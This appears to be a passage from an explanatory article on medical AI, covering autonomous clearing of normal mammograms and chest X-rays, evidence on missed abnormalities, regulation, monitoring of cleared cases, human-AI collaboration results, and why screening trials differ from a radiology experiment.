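This kind of automation is now legal in the European Union. In September 2026, Vara announced the first CE mark, the EU's safety certification, for an AI that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The potential savings are large because the company estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports.

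ChestLink, a commercial AI from the company Oxipit, applies selective automation to chest X-rays. Since 2022 it has been certified in Europe to report X-rays by itself, but only those with no abnormalities. Oxipit estimates that it can handle 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray reports. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays to find out what share it can safely clear there. According to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, the imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit.

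Oxipit claims a sensitivity of 99.9%, meaning that ChestLink would wrongly clear only one in 1,000 abnormal X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of various AI systems that sort chest X-rays in this way. Six of them show how much the results differ:

| Setting | X-rays | Share the AI cleared | Abnormal X-rays the AI cleared | Abnormal share of cleared X-rays |
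|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 5.0% |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 of 225 (8.0%) | 2.0% |
| South Korean health checks | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 0.7% |
| Visa checks in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 0.08% |
| Indian health system | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33.3%) | 0.10% |

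The last two columns can give opposite impressions. In the Indian study, the AI cleared a third of all the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal. Abnormal X-rays were so rare there that clearing every X-ray would have given a rate of only three in 1,000. In the Danish study, the AI cleared fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but it would have saved little work because it cleared only 130 of the 1,529 X-rays in total. The review lists the share cleared in that study as 28%, but that is the share of normal X-rays cleared.

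Vasilev and colleagues conclude in their review that such systems are ready for clinical use. They rely partly on their own Russian study of 575,549 X-rays, the only large one under real-world conditions. The AI in that study cleared 54.8% of the X-rays, and 290 of those, fewer than one in 1,000, were abnormal. They also report that its specificity (the share of normal X-rays that the AI recognizes as normal) was 100%. That isn't credible, because it would mean that 45% of people in the general population had an abnormal X-ray, and they give the usual share as 1% to 20%. It seems more likely that nobody checked all the flagged X-rays for false alarms. Only two of the 11 studies in the review tested an AI on X-rays as they came in, and Vasilev and colleagues rated five as having a high risk of bias.

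Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that Britain doesn't allow autonomous reporting, because its radiation rules require a human to sign every report. The rules also define a report as a clinical evaluation that takes account of why the doctor ordered the X-ray. Suppose a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss has a normal X-ray. An AI that sees only the image could correctly report it as normal, but it couldn't know that the patient may still need a CT scan.

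The US Food and Drug Administration has given a "breakthrough" designation to First Read, an AI that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation is meant to speed up the agency's review, but it isn't permission to sell the product.

Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the AI clears, they stop noticing its mistakes on them. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample, but the sample has to be large to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose an AI clears 20,000 X-rays a year, 20 of which are abnormal, and radiologists recheck 5% of them. They would expect to find one mistake a year. If the AI's error rate doubled, they would expect to find two, and they couldn't distinguish that increase from chance.

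Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who read only difficult cases may tire, become less confident about what normal looks like, and change their threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal. The delegation policies for the radiology data rest on the assumption that this won't happen. A hospital could reduce the risk by leaving some normal X-rays in the radiologists' lists.

### Better than people, or better than both

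The screening trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Complementarity is harder to achieve, because the person and the AI together must also beat the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined both comparisons in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, all measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

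On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred in tasks where people made a decision. Results were significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

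Combining people's judgments with the AI's tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people recognized fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they managed 69%.

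We would expect this pattern if people give their own judgement too much weight. That mistake does little harm when they're better than the AI, since they can still pick up some of what it adds, but when the AI is better, they overrule it too often. We can't tell from an average over such different tasks whether this is the cause. Another possible explanation is that people who are better than the AI have more private information.

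The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but a later trial described by Sánchez fits the pattern. Doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had all the information GPT-4 had, but those who used it lost most of its advantage over doctors working without it. Today's models are much stronger, so such losses are more likely if doctors use them in the same way.

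Results are more encouraging in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 685 patients in which an AI pointed out possible growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rate was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients got cancer.

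When the AI in the colonoscopy trials pointed to a spot, doctors could look at it and judge for themselves, so the AI mainly corrected failures to notice something. They didn't need to work out how much an AI score should change their minds, as a doctor must when shown "60% probability of pneumonia" with nothing comparable to check.

Using AI may also make people worse at working without it. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that tests its AI after a year of use could overestimate the benefit, because the doctors it uses for comparison have become worse. It would also be riskier to send cases to a doctor without showing them the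 AI score, as the best policy for the radiologists often did.

### Why the trials and the radiology experiment differ

MASAI and PRAIM found clear gains, while the radiologists in the experiment showed no average improvement with AI. The studies differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Radiology experiment | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same radiologists without AI | Two radiologists without AI | Two radiologists without AI |
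| Readers per case with AI | One | One, or two at the highest risk | Two |
| What the AI showed | A probability for every case | A risk score, then marks on suspicious cases | A "normal" tag, or an alert after a reading |
| Share of positive cases | About 15% | About 0.6% | About 0.6% |
| Judged against | Five experts | Tissue samples | Tissue samples |

A program can beat standard care even if its radiologists use the AI badly. Suppose radiologists find 74 of 100 cancers without help, and an AI alerts them to 20 of the other 26. If they wrongly reject half of these alerts, they still find 84 cancers, and the program looks like a success. Radiologists who combined the alerts correctly with their own readings might have found 90 or more. The radiology experiment could detect such a shortfall because it estimated a Bayesian benchmark, which the screening studies lack.

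MASAI mostly replaced a second radiologist with an AI, rather than giving an AI to a radiologist who already worked alone. Steyvers and colleagues found that two people's errors in classifying photographs are more alike than a person's and an AI's. If the same is true of mammograms, an equally good AI should be a better second reader than another radiologist, even when the first radiologist makes imperfect use of it.

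The AI's output also differed from that in the radiology experiment, where uncertain assessments did harm. PRAIM's software never displayed such assessments. MASAI's showed intermediate scores, but a score of 5 on its scale means only that the mammogram is near the middle of the ranking and almost certainly normal, so it is much less likely to mislead a radiologist than a 50% probability of disease.

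The studies also measure outcomes differently. A biopsy is better evidence than the opinion of five experts, but in screening, only women with suspicious findings get one. The radiology experiment had an expert assessment of every case, so it could count both false positives and false negatives. In screening, missed cancers are found only if they cause symptoms or appear at a later screening, which is why the interval cancers in MASAI are important.

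Finally, the AI systems differ. The radiology experiment used CheXpert, which dates from 2019 and covers many findings, whereas Transpara and Vara's AI are commercial products for finding one disease. But even a newer version of the same product doesn't necessarily help radiologists more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of an AI on past mammograms from Norway. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists hadn't detected, the share stayed at about 45%.

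The new version therefore got better mainly at recognizing cancers that radiologists already find, and Amin and colleagues point out that this kind of improvement helps doctors little. No AI could have caught all the interval cancers, because some weren't yet visible at screening. The new version's AUROC for all cancers was 0.928, almost the same as that of other systems tested in Norway. The Norwegian researchers suggest that AI may be approaching the limit of what it can achieve alone with mammograms, and that the remaining problem may be how best to combine it with radiologists.
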